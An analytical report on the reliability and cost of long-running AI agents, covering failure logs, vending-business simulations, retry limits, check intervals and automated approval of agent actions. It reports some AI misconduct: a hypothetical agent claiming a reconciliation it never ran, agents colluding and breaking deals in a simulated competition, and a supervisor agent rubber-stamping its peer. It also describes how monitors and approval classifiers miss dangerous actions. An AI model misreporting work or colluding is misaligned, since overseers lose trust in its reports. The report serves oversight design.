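A reviewer that sees only the agent's actions will rarely notice a forgotten requirement, because the actions look normal. In the live-review test, the model caught 3% of such failures when given only the task's name and 22% when given the requirements. The company should therefore keep the original brief unedited, outside the agent's notes, and give it to every reviewer. It should also enforce instructions such as "email no customers before finance approves" with permission settings, so they hold even if the agent forgets them.

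Malformed tool calls, which are outputs the software cannot read as a valid action, are easier to detect. They appeared in 21% of the runs in Mittal's study, and more often in longer runs. A longer run has more turns in which a bad call can occur, so this increase does not show that agents get worse at formatting. A company can check whether they do by counting bad calls per turn.

A well-formed call with wrong contents is harder to catch. In some Villanova runs, an agent passed a placeholder, such as "your Google Maps API key", to a tool that then reported success. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment with planted tool faults. Agents reported the problem in 91% of trials when a tool returned an error message, but in only 59% when it returned a believable wrong value. A tool will therefore miss many bad calls if it checks only their format and not whether the values make sense.

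Zhao and colleagues studied what agents did after a run had passed the point of no recovery. In 24% of the runs the agent mainly repaired the wrong problem, and in 15% it mainly repeated the same approach. These two kinds of loop accounted for 68% of the wasted steps. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12, which suggests setting a limit on repair attempts, after which the agent must stop or ask for help.

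A counter can find an agent that repeats the same call, but other breakdowns are harder to define. Khanal and colleagues report "meltdowns", in which an agent loops or uses tools incoherently, in up to 19% of runs by the strongest models they tested. Their detector flags a sudden rise in the variety of tools used over five steps. It would miss an agent that keeps repeating one call, because the variety stays low, and it might flag a capable agent that switches methods. The high rate among strong models may partly reflect this choice of measure.

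### Whether to shorten the context

The context is the text the model receives at each step, including the brief, earlier actions and their results. Companies shorten it to save money and in the hope that the agent will lose track of less.

Mittal tested one way of shortening the history a model sees, using all the study's synthetic tasks except the hidden chain of links. In one version, the model received one instruction per turn and saw the full history. In another, it saw only recent turns and a carried-over record of the current state. Success declined faster with the shortened history, where each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 50%, compared with about 36% with the full history. At those rates, an agent that succeeded 90% of the time at two steps would succeed 61% of the time at 32 steps with the full history, but only 36% with the shortened one.

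The experiment does not establish Mittal's conclusion that the number of steps, rather than the length of the context, causes the decline. The shortened version removed information that the models may have needed, which could explain the worse results. The tasks also had at most 32 short instructions, too little text to test the effect of a very long context. The result does show that cutting off old history can hurt performance, at least for the older and smaller models in the study.

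More selective methods have done better. Wang and colleagues describe ACON, a 2026 method that learns from an agent's past failures what its summaries should keep. It cut peak context length by 26% to 54% and raised success on three sets of tasks. They also describe LongHorizon-Harness, which stores the task's state outside the context and updates it with facts checked against the environment. Its developers report gains on two benchmarks for computer work.

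Adding a memory is also a risky alternative. When Khanal and colleagues gave their agents a notepad, none of the ten models scored better on long tasks, and some scored worse. Part of the harm may come from the test's limits on steps and text, since writing notes counts toward both.

Clearing some of the history may also help. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, errors planted in the history made later answers worse, though not in models trained to reason first. The evidence therefore supports removing failed attempts and bulky output while keeping the exact wording of the brief, and the verified facts with their sources. A company can test this by running the same tasks with and without the summaries.

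### Agents that run businesses

Simulated businesses test agents on months of interdependent decisions. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs one vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying fees. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent assumed its orders had arrived when they had not. When it could not restock the machine, it looked for a support team that did not exist, announced that the business was closing and later complained about fees charged after the closure. According to Wang and colleagues, every model tested had runs that broke down through misread deliveries, forgotten orders or loops. The breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up.

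The second version of Vending-Bench simulates a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives an estimate of about $63,000 a year for a strong human strategy. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a test where agents competed for the same customers. Because of that competition, the balance can't be fairly compared with the human estimate.

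A newer simulation allows a fairer comparison. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each agent 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan for 180 simulated days. They ran five recent models three times each and compared them with a conventional program that sets stock levels from recent sales.

| | Average final assets (yuan) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 |
| Conventional program | 211,000 |
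| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 |

Every run made money, so these agents did not break down as the early ones did. But in 13 of the 15 runs, daily growth in assets was lower late in the simulation than early on. Weather, holidays and leftover stock also changed, so Shi and colleagues do not attribute the fall to the agents alone.

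Some errors in the logs persisted for days. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three. The software rejected the requests, and the agent placed the three units in one machine. On day 168 it made the same four requests again, even though it had a notebook for recording such lessons. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, including 80 more units of a product when the warehouse already had 2,158 of them. A rule that compared each order with existing stock would have caught this at once.

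In a real shop, an agent also has to deal with customers who push back. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a longer trial with newer models, better tools and more locations, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to check both the price and the delivery date with its research tools before quoting either. But Anthropic changed many things at once, and staff grew tired of pressing the agent for discounts, so the gain cannot be credited to any one change.

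The trial also showed problems with using one agent to supervise another. Anthropic added a "CEO" agent, built on the same model, to approve financial decisions. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the supervisor shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots.

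### Classifying a company's own failures

A company can apply the same approach to its own logs with four entries for each failed run:

1. Origin: the earliest step at which correcting something would probably have saved the run, and the kind of error made there.
2. First visible symptom: the first sign that a person or program could have noticed without knowing how the run would end.
3. Contrary evidence: anything in the log that contradicted the error, and whether the agent acted on it.
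4. Check: the simplest inspection that would have used this evidence, and the last step at which it would have helped.

The table shows how the entries might look for the billing migration. All the failures are hypothetical.

| Origin | First visible symptom | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The brief leaves out customers with annual contracts | Fewer customers in the new system than in the old | Have the billing team approve the requirements before the run |
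| The agent assumes that amounts are in dollars when they are in cents | Test invoices are 100 times too high | Compare ten known invoices before changing any records |
| The agent reports a reconciliation it never ran | The log contains no such command | Accept a claim only with the output that supports it |
| The agent forgets that it may not email customers | An email appears in the outgoing queue | Block email until a person approves it |
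| The agent doesn't know how the old system bills part of a month | Wrong totals for customers who changed plans | Recalculate past invoices and compare them |
| The agent repeats an import that keeps failing | The same error appears three times | Stop after a fixed number of repeats |
| The software crashes and marks the run as complete | The last step has no result | Record crashes separately and compare record counts |

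Two people should independently classify some of the same runs, because where an error began is often a matter of judgment. A model can draft the entries if people make the final decision, as in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Before relying on a new check, the company should test it on logs cut off partway, including logs of successful runs, to see how early it detects errors and how often it raises false alarms.

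The 60-task test described earlier would produce about 18 failures if the agent's horizon were 10 hours. If six of them had the same kind of origin, the true share of failures with that origin could be anywhere from 16% to 56%. That estimate is precise enough to choose which check to build first, but not to rank the rest.

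## Calculating the cost of an accepted result

A company can compare an agent with a person by the cost of one accepted result, meaning output that passes review and goes into use, whether or not it is correct. For this it needs both the success curve, which shows how many attempts a job is likely to need, and the logs of failed runs, which show which errors a reviewer could miss.

### From one attempt to one accepted result

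The calculation needs five quantities:

- *p*, the agent's success rate on tasks of this length
- *m*, the miss rate, or the share of failed results that review wrongly accepts
- *c*, the computing cost of one attempt
- *v*, the cost of reviewing one attempt
- *L*, the loss from one wrongly accepted result, including repairs and refunds

An attempt can pass review because the result is correct, which has probability *p*, or because the result is wrong and the reviewer misses the error, which has probability (1 − *p*)*m*. The chance that an attempt passes is the sum of the two. If the company keeps trying until a result passes, and every attempt has the same chance, the average number of attempts is one divided by that sum. Each attempt costs *c* + *v* and adds an expected loss of *L*(1 − *p*)*m*. Multiplying the cost of an attempt by the number of attempts gives:

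cost per accepted result = (c + v + L(1 − p)m) / (p + (1 − p)m)

The share of accepted results that are wrong is (1 − *p*)*m* divided by the same denominator.

For the 8-hour billing migration, the Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 gives a success rate of 54.5%, and the other curves give nearly the same rate. Computing costs $140.80 per attempt and review costs $240. The example's inputs are all assumptions, including that reviewers miss 10% of failed migrations and that each miss costs the company $5,000.

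About 4.5% of attempts then end in a wrongly accepted result, which adds $227 to the $380.80 for computing and review and brings the average cost of an attempt to $608. Since 59.1% of attempts pass review, the company needs an average of 1.69 attempts per accepted result, at a total cost of $1,029, compared with $1,200 for a human. The $1,029 consists of $238 for computing, $406 for review and $385 for losses from missed errors.

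About one accepted result in 13 (7.7%) is wrong. The $385 is an average of many results that cause no loss and a few that cost $5,000 each, so a company with only a handful of migrations would also need a reserve.

Leaving *L* out of the formula makes careless review look efficient. If reviewers missed half of all failures, more attempts would pass, and the cost of computing and review per accepted result would fall from $645 to $493. The full cost, including *L*, would rise to $1,964. A company that tracks only its spending on agents and reviewers per finished task could see that figure fall while its losses grow.

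Reviewers can also reject good work, which the formula leaves out. If they rejected 10% of correct migrations, the cost per accepted result would rise to $1,134, and the agent's advantage over a human would shrink by more than half.

### Shorter and longer jobs

The table repeats the calculation for other task lengths with the same 10-hour horizon, miss rate and $5,000 loss. The break-even loss is the value of *L* at which the agent and the human cost the same.

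| Task length | Success rate | Agent, per accepted result | Human | Accepted results that are wrong | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | $149 | $150 | 1.9% | $5,100 |
| 4 hours | 67% | $505 | $600 | 4.7% | $7,000 |
| 8 hours | 55% | $1,029 | $1,200 | 7.7% | $7,200 |
| 16 hours | 40% | $2,314 | $2,400 | 13.1% | $5,700 |
| 24 hours | 31% | $3,927 | $3,600 | 18.2% | $3,200 |

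The agent's advantage is largest for jobs of 4 to 8 hours, at about 15%, and disappears at about 18 hours. On longer jobs, failed attempts use up the savings. On the one-hour job, the agent usually succeeds but costs almost the same as a human, because the job takes only $150 of human labour and a 1.9% chance of a $5,000 loss cancels the savings. An error in a short job can often do less damage than one in a full migration. If a missed error on the one-hour job cost $500, the agent's result would cost $65.

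The choice of curve matters more as jobs get longer. Under the exponential curve, the 24-hour job would cost $5,721 per accepted result.

For still longer jobs, repeated attempts become too expensive even if review catches every failure, in which case there are no losses to count and the cost is (*c* + *v*)/*p*. Under the Weibull curve, a 40-hour job would cost about $9,400, compared with $6,000 for a human, and an 80-hour job would cost about $42,600, compared with $12,000. The exponential curve would put the 80-hour job at almost $975,000. Doubling the length of a job doubles both the human's cost and the agent's cost per attempt, but the agent also needs more attempts.

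Even if computing were free, a person would still have to do almost five 8-hour reviews for every success on the 40-hour job. Those reviews would cost the company $5,900, almost as much as paying a person to do the job.

### Counting human mistakes

The comparison so far assumes that the human never makes a mistake, which favours the human. Suppose the company's billing engineers get 5% of migrations wrong and nobody reviews their work. If each error costs $5,000, a migration done by an engineer costs $1,450 on average.

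The company could also review the engineers' work as it reviews the agent's, for $240 and with the same 10% miss rate. If an engineer has to start over after each rejection, an accepted result costs $1,534, and only 0.5% of accepted results are wrong. With these inputs, the agent is cheapest if a missed error costs less than about $12,000, and a reviewed engineer is cheapest above that. The break-even loss was $7,200 in the calculation that assumed a perfect human.

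The company should therefore measure the human error rate as carefully as the agent's. The results of METR's human testers are a poor guide because the testers did not know the systems as well as a company's own engineers do. Credit notes, corrected invoices and emergency fixes after past migrations are better evidence. The company should use the same definition of an error for humans and agents, since it will find more agent errors if it looks harder for them.

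*L* may also differ between the two, because an engineer who has doubts about an annual contract may mention them when handing over the work, while an agent may not. A warning gives the company a chance to fix the error cheaply.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time for the 8-hour migration.

| Change | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|
| None | $1,029 |
| Computing cost halved | $910 |
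| Miss rate halved | $870 |
| Review cost halved, with the same miss rate | $826 |
| 50% horizon doubled to 20 hours | $776 |
| 50% horizon cut to 2.5 hours | $2,339 |

The cost depends most on the horizon, which is also the least certain input. If the horizon were 2.5 hours, a migration by the agent would cost almost twice as much as one by a human.

In this example, review makes up 63% of the cost of an attempt, more than computing. Its share falls to 46% if review takes 10% of the task length instead of 20%, and rises to 79% if computing costs $8 per human-hour instead of $17.60. Work that a program can check reliably, such as code with a thorough test suite, costs much less than work that a person has to read.

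Review time and the miss rate are also linked, so a company can seldom halve one without raising the other. It can estimate the miss rate by planting known errors in finished work and counting how many the reviewers miss. The planted errors should resemble those in the company's own failure logs, because a reviewer who catches missing records may still overlook a wrong currency unit.

### Failed runs that leave damage behind

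The formula assumes that a failed run caught in review costs only the computing and the review. That is reasonable when an agent edits a private copy of the code, which the company can delete. But the billing agent also changes production records and emails customers, so a failed run may do damage before a reviewer rejects it.

Let *D* be the average cost of cleaning up after a failed run that review catches. This adds *D*(1 − *p*)(1 − *m*) to the numerator of the formula. In the example, review catches failures in 41% of attempts, and a *D* of $247, or about 1 hour 40 minutes of an engineer's time, would raise the agent's cost to the human's $1,200. Restoring production records after a bad import could easily take longer.

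The cost per accepted result therefore depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent works on a copy and the company applies the changes only after review, *D* is close to zero. If it works on live systems, the company has to estimate *D* from past incidents or a cleanup rehearsal.

### When to stop retrying

The formula also assumes that a retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt, which METR's repeated runs make unlikely.

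Suppose that the agent always succeeds on 40% of 8-hour migrations, succeeds half the time on 29%, and never succeeds on 31%. Its average success rate is still 54.5%. The split resembles METR's results for GPT-5 near its horizon. The table shows the average cost per migration, to the nearest $10, assuming that a person takes over after a fixed number of rejected attempts and makes no mistakes.

| Attempts allowed | Cost if every attempt has the same chance | Cost with the mix of tasks | Wrong results per 100 migrations with the mix |
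|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,100 | $1,100 | 5 |
| 2 | $1,060 | $1,310 | 8 |
| 3 | $1,040 | $1,500 | 11 |
| No limit | $1,030 | $3,220 | 34 |

The company should hand a migration to a person after one rejected attempt, because the mix includes migrations the agent cannot do. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the company would do better to keep retrying. Without a limit on retries, the agent attempts each migration it cannot do until a reviewer misses the failure and the wrong result goes into use. This takes ten attempts on average and costs $3,808 in computing and review, plus a $5,000 loss from the wrong result.

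A retry is worthwhile only if its expected cost per accepted result is lower than the cost of handing the job to a person. That expected cost depends on the agent's chance of success after a rejection. For the 8-hour migration, the agent would need at least a 48% chance of success on the retry. With the mix above, it has about a 16% chance, because two thirds of the migrations rejected in review are ones it cannot do.

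The company can estimate the agent's chance of succeeding on a retry by running it once more on each task it failed in testing. The 60-task test described earlier would produce about 18 failures. If the agent succeeded on three of those when retried, the 95% interval for that chance would be about 4% to 41%. The estimate would be rough because the tasks differ in length, but it would be a reason not to retry 8-hour jobs automatically.

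A retry makes more sense when the company knows why the attempt failed and has removed the cause. If the provider's service went down, the next attempt has roughly the original chance of success once service is restored. If the brief left out customers with annual contracts, the company can add them and rerun the agent. A different model may also succeed where the first failed, though the company should test it on the failed tasks before paying for it.

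The limit on attempts should depend on the job. Several attempts may be worthwhile, even if each has a low chance of success, when a program can check each result in seconds and failures leave no damage. But when each attempt needs 1.6 hours of review, one attempt is often enough.

### What an hour of agent work costs

The example's computing cost of $17.60 per human-hour corresponds to 80 model calls at 22 cents each. If the example's other inputs stay the same, the agent is cheaper than a human as long as computing costs less than about $30 per human-hour. Published estimates of computing cost fall on both sides of that threshold.

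In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a chart that METR published with its results for GPT-5. The chart shows how each agent's 50% horizon grew as METR allowed it to spend more on a task. Ord divided the spending by the horizon to get a cost per hour of human work. He then found the point on each curve where this cost was lowest, which he called the "sweet spot".

At the task lengths where they are most cost-effective, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. Human engineers cost about $120 an hour. The agents cost much more as tasks approach their longest horizons. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on 2-hour tasks. Because these attempts fail half the time, the cost per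 success would be about twice as high, even before adding the cost of review.

Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising as horizons grew. But he doubted the prices for OpenAI's models, which METR had estimated from the prices of an older model, o1, and thought the true costs might be several times lower. Without the expensive OpenAI models, the evidence of a rise is much weaker.

Ord's method probably overstates costs for the other models too. METR's chart applies one spending limit to all tasks, so each point shows the most an agent could spend on any one task. Many runs finish well below the limit, and a few expensive successes on very long tasks can raise the horizon. Dividing the limit by the horizon therefore gives more than the agent typically spends on an hour of work. Ord's analysis dates from December 2025 and covers models that have since been replaced, so it is now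 mainly useful as a warning that the same agent can cost ten times more per hour near the limit of its ability.

A company can measure its own cost from provider bills if it includes failed runs and separates the types of token. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), 90% of the tokens used by coding agents at low thinking effort were cached input, earlier text sent to the model again at a discount. Output made up under 4% of the tokens but 54% of the spending at one provider's list prices. An estimate that applies a single price to all tokens could therefore be far off.

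The cheapest setting for one attempt may also cost more per accepted result. On one task in the same study, agents given the raw description of a software fault fixed it 47% of the time at low thinking effort and 99% at higher effort. Across ten more structured descriptions of the same fault, they fixed it 99.6% of the time. But on four of the five tasks, success was at or near 100% in almost every setting, so the extra effort mostly made no difference to success. The company has to test on its own work whether higher effort lowers the cost per accepted result.

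### Whether falling prices will change the result

Prices per token are a poor guide to the price of finished work, since newer models may use more tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) instead multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available prices. They estimated that, between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for the models that offered the best performance for their price.

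Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. A company that needs a fixed level of ability can therefore expect its costs to fall, while one that always moves to the best model may see them rise. The estimate for agents is the weakest part of the study, because its only software engineering benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, had 21 data points from 19 models, and the uncertainty was much larger than for the science and mathematics tests.

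In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling even faster, by a factor of 13 a year. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Epoch counted the tokens used and assumed that buyers always switch to the cheapest model that reaches that score. The cost of answering a hard science question at a fixed accuracy fell from $0.30 to $0.0004 in less than 18 months. But all five benchmarks consisted of mathematics problems, science questions or puzzles, and none measured long agent runs. The decline also slowed, from 66% a quarter when a level of performance was new to 32% a quarter two years later.

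Real buyers will save less than that. A company that switches its billing agent to a new model has to measure the success curve and the miss rate again, which takes staff time whether or not the new model is better. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* adds that the cheapest models are often distilled, or trained to imitate larger ones. Distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work, so part of the measured fall may not carry over to a company's own tasks.

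In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen. Zhu compared posted prices with a measure of model ability built from 64 benchmarks. At constant quality, the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval: 10% to 59%), though there was no clear fall after January 2026.

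For completed tasks, Zhu's main estimate was a fall of 38% a year, but the interval ran from a fall of 77% to a rise of 86%. Two other estimates were rises, and their intervals also included no change. The main problem was that Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, in the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to all earlier months. A November 2026 revision withdrew the paper's earlier result on completed tasks for lack of support. This does not contradict Epoch AI's estimate, because Zhu's task data covered only 14 of the 87 models used in that estimate.

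Even if computing became 13 times cheaper, as in the fastest of these declines, and nothing else changed, the cost per accepted result in the billing example would fall only from $1,029 to $809, because review and missed errors would cost the same. A better model could save more, even at a higher price. If a new model doubled the agent's horizon to 20 hours, the company could pay up to 2.3 times as much for computing before an accepted migration cost more than it does now.

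## Setting how often the agent's work is checked

Cheaper computing does not shorten the time an error goes unnoticed. If the billing agent starts corrupting production records in its second hour of work and nobody looks until the final review, the damage builds up for six more hours. The company can instead check the agent during the run. More frequent checks cost more but leave less time for damage, and the best interval balances the two.

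### The interval with the lowest cost

Four quantities determine the interval, all measured against human-hours of work:

- *v*, the cost of one check
- *h*, the hazard rate per human-hour
- *c*, the computing cost per human-hour
- *d*, the damage an undetected error does during each further human-hour of work

Suppose the company checks the agent after every *T* human-hours and each check finds any error. The agent then returns to its state at the previous check and repeats the work. Checking costs *v*/*T* per human-hour. The chance of an error within an interval is about *hT*, provided this is small. On average the error occurs halfway through and does damage for the other half, which costs *dT*/2. The agent also has to repeat the whole interval, at a cost of *cT*, because the previous check is the last point at which anyone knew the work was correct. Adding these up gives:

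cost per human-hour = v/T + hT(c + d/2)

Longer intervals lower the first term and raise the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

T = √(v / (h(c + d/2)))

For the billing migration, assume a check costs $30, or 12 minutes of an engineer's time, and an undetected error does $500 of damage per human-hour. With a constant hazard rate *h*, the 10-hour horizon implies that *h* is ln(2)/10, or 6.9% per human-hour. Compute costs $17.60. The best interval is about 1.3 human-hours, or six checks in the 8-hour migration. If the agent does 8 human-hours of work in one hour of real time, a check is due about every 10 minutes.

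With these six checks, the migration would cost about $790, including computing, damage and the $240 final review. With the final review alone, it would cost about $2,280, because 43% of attempts would fail and each error would do damage until the end of the run. A human would cost $1,200, so in this example the agent is worth using only if somebody checks it during the run.

The agent has to stop and wait during each check, because a check takes 12 minutes and one is due every 10 minutes. If it kept working, it would do another 1.6 human-hours of work during each check, and any error would do $800 more damage. The extra damage would add an average of $55 per human-hour over the run, more than the $47 that checks and errors cost together at the best interval. With pauses, the run takes a little over two hours, which is still much faster than a person.

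The damage rate changes the interval a great deal:

| Damage per human-hour | Interval in human-hours | Interval on the clock | Checks and errors, per human-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5.0 | 37 minutes | $12 |
| $50 | 3.2 | 24 minutes | $19 |
| $500 | 1.3 | 10 minutes | $47 |
| $5,000 | 0.4 | 3 minutes | $145 |

At $5,000, checks and errors alone cost nearly as much as the $150 an hour a human costs. Lowering the damage rate, for instance with a quota on how many records the agent can change, would be better for the company than checking every three minutes.

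The best interval is less sensitive to errors in the hazard rate. If the true horizon were 2.5 hours instead of 10, the hazard rate would be four times as high, but the best interval would only halve. A company that kept checking every 1.3 human-hours would pay 25% more than the minimum for checks and errors. A rough estimate of the horizon is therefore good enough for scheduling checks, though it may not be for deciding whether to use the agent.

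The calculation also assumes that an agent redoing failed work succeeds at the same rate as on its first attempt. Agents often fail again on tasks they have failed once, so an agent that fails the same interval twice should hand it to a person.

### Why Young's formula gives a longer interval

Engineers who run long computations have a similar problem. They save the state of the job at intervals so that a crash destroys only the work since the last save, but each save takes time. The standard way to set the interval is Young's formula, which *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) gives as approximately √(2*Cμ*), where *C* is the time a save takes and *μ* is the average time between failures. In the notation used here, that is √(2*v*/(*hc*)).

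Young's formula has a factor of 2 and no damage term because a crash is obvious at once. According to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013), a fault comes on average halfway between saves, whatever the distribution of faults. A crash therefore loses half an interval of work on average, and the stopped computer does no further harm. An agent with a false belief keeps working until the next check, so the whole interval is lost. If errors did no damage, the best interval for the billing agent would be 5 human-hours, compared with 7 under Young's formula. The $500 damage rate shortens it to 1.3.

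Aupy and colleagues studied silent errors, such as data that a fault corrupts without stopping the program. They showed that a delay in detecting errors increases the loss from each one but barely changes the best interval. They recommend verifying the work just before saving it, since otherwise the last saved copy may contain the error. When saving is much cheaper than verifying, they save several times between verifications. That would suit the billing agent, because a copy of its working files costs far less than $30 of an engineer's time.

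Young's formula can fail when a system does not return to a single earlier state. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) describes software that repeats only the tasks affected by a fault, and leaves open whether the formula still holds for such software. The same doubt applies to agents. If engineers can correct 40 faulty customer records without repeating the rest, recovering from the error takes less computing than the formula implies. Other errors, such as emails already sent, cannot be undone.

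There is some direct evidence that the approach works for agents. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived a formula of this type and tested it on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. Using forecasts fixed in advance, they identified the cheapest interval at every price of checking they tried. However, their theory counts only computing resources, and their comparison of checking policies used a program to check each segment of work. The results are therefore weak evidence about human reviewers or damage to outside systems.

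### Checks that miss errors

Few checks find every error. If each check has a 70% chance of catching an error, the error lasts an average of half an interval until the next check, plus 0.43 intervals for the checks that miss it. The average delay nearly doubles, from 0.5 intervals with perfect checks to 0.93. In the billing example, the delay rises from 38 to 71 minutes of human work, and the average damage per error rises from about $320 to $590.

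For a check that catches a share *r* of errors, the formula becomes:

T = √(v / (h(c/r + d(1/r − 1/2))))

With an *r* of 0.7, the best interval falls to 0.94 human-hours, and checks and errors cost $64 per human-hour instead of $47.

Under the same formula, a cheap, weak check can be better than an expensive, good one. Suppose a check by a model costs $1 and catches 29% of errors each time, the rate from the live-review test described earlier. The company would run it about once every 6 minutes of human work, at a total cost of $21 per human-hour. False alarms would reduce this advantage. If 5% of checks raised one and each took $30 of an engineer's time, the total cost would be $33 per human-hour.

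These figures depend on each check having a fresh chance of finding the error, which is doubtful when the same reviewer looks at the same work again. A model without information on how the company bills annual contracts will miss the same billing error at every check. Suppose 30% of errors can't be caught by any check before the final review, while the rest are caught at the next check. The average delay in an 8-hour run is then about 1.6 human-hours, and checking more often hardly helps, so the company needs a different kind of check for that 30%.

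### When the hazard rate changes during a run

If the hazard rate changes during a run, the best interval between checks is shorter where the rate is higher. The interval varies with the inverse square root of the rate, so a hazard rate four times as high halves it. If the hazard rate fell during the run, following a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, the best interval would grow from 1.0 human-hours after the first hour to 1.6 after the eighth. If it rose, with a shape of 1.5, the interval would shrink from 1.8 to 1.1. In both cases, evenly spaced checks would cost at most about 7% more than the minimum at these points. Even spacing is a sensible default because we cannot tell from success curves whether individual runs become safer as they go on.

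A change in the kind of work the agent does is a stronger reason to adjust the interval between checks. While the billing agent edits a private copy of the code, an error does little damage, so an interval of several hours is reasonable. Once it starts writing to production records, the interval should fall to 1.3 human-hours. The company should also check the work just before this change, because the errors that determine a run's outcome often occur early and the agent may carry one into production.

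### What each kind of check can find

The formula treats a check as a price and a catch rate, but checks also differ in which errors they can find at all.

| Kind of check | What the reviewer or program sees | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | One proposed action at a time | Constant attention and waiting | Harmless-looking actions that follow from a false belief |
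| Review at milestones | A plan or a finished stage | Skilled time, while the agent waits | Damage between milestones |
| Sampling | A random share of records or runs | Skilled time, in proportion to the sample | Rare errors |
| Automated tests | Properties that somebody specified beforehand | Writing and maintaining the tests | Errors nobody anticipated |
| Monitoring of the whole run | The sequence of actions, sometimes with the agent's reasoning | Extra computing throughout | Plausible work that is wrong |

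### Approving every action

Having a person approve each action is expensive, though it seems the safest choice. At 80 model calls per human-hour, the billing migration involves about 640 actions. If an engineer spends 15 seconds on each, approval takes 2 hours 40 minutes and costs $400, more than computing and final review combined.

People also stop reading the approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of them. Most actions are routine, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test for it, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one of the approval requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier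 blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a company's engineers, so the 13.6% may understate the figure for real work. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with its classifier as the default. Even so, the fall during a session is a warning for long runs. The engineer approving the billing agent's actions would reach the fiftieth request with 92% of the run left.

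Experienced users have moved away from approving every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

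The data fit that interpretation but do not establish it. Anthropic measured how often users interrupted, not whether they caught errors in time. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and in 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most of these sessions were very different from an 8-hour migration.

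The same study found less human involvement in harder work. On Anthropic's programming interface, where companies build their own agents, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because an AI model classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Claude Code also stopped to ask questions more often on complex tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions are useful but cannot replace checks, because an agent that is confident but wrong has no reason to ask.

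### Automating the approvals

A second model can approve routine actions and stop the agent only at risky ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no approval. For most other actions, a fast filter flags any that look dangerous, and a slower model examines those. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias them toward approving. If they block an action, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop or ask a person.

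In Anthropic's tests, the full system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of the dangerous ones that agents had attempted in real sessions. The tests included only 52 of these dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" work, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

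OpenAI has a similar system for Codex, its coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment, and a reviewing model approves or refuses requests to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer alternative for 4 of the 7 and stopped to ask the user about the other 3, whereas manual approval would have meant interrupting someone for all 720.

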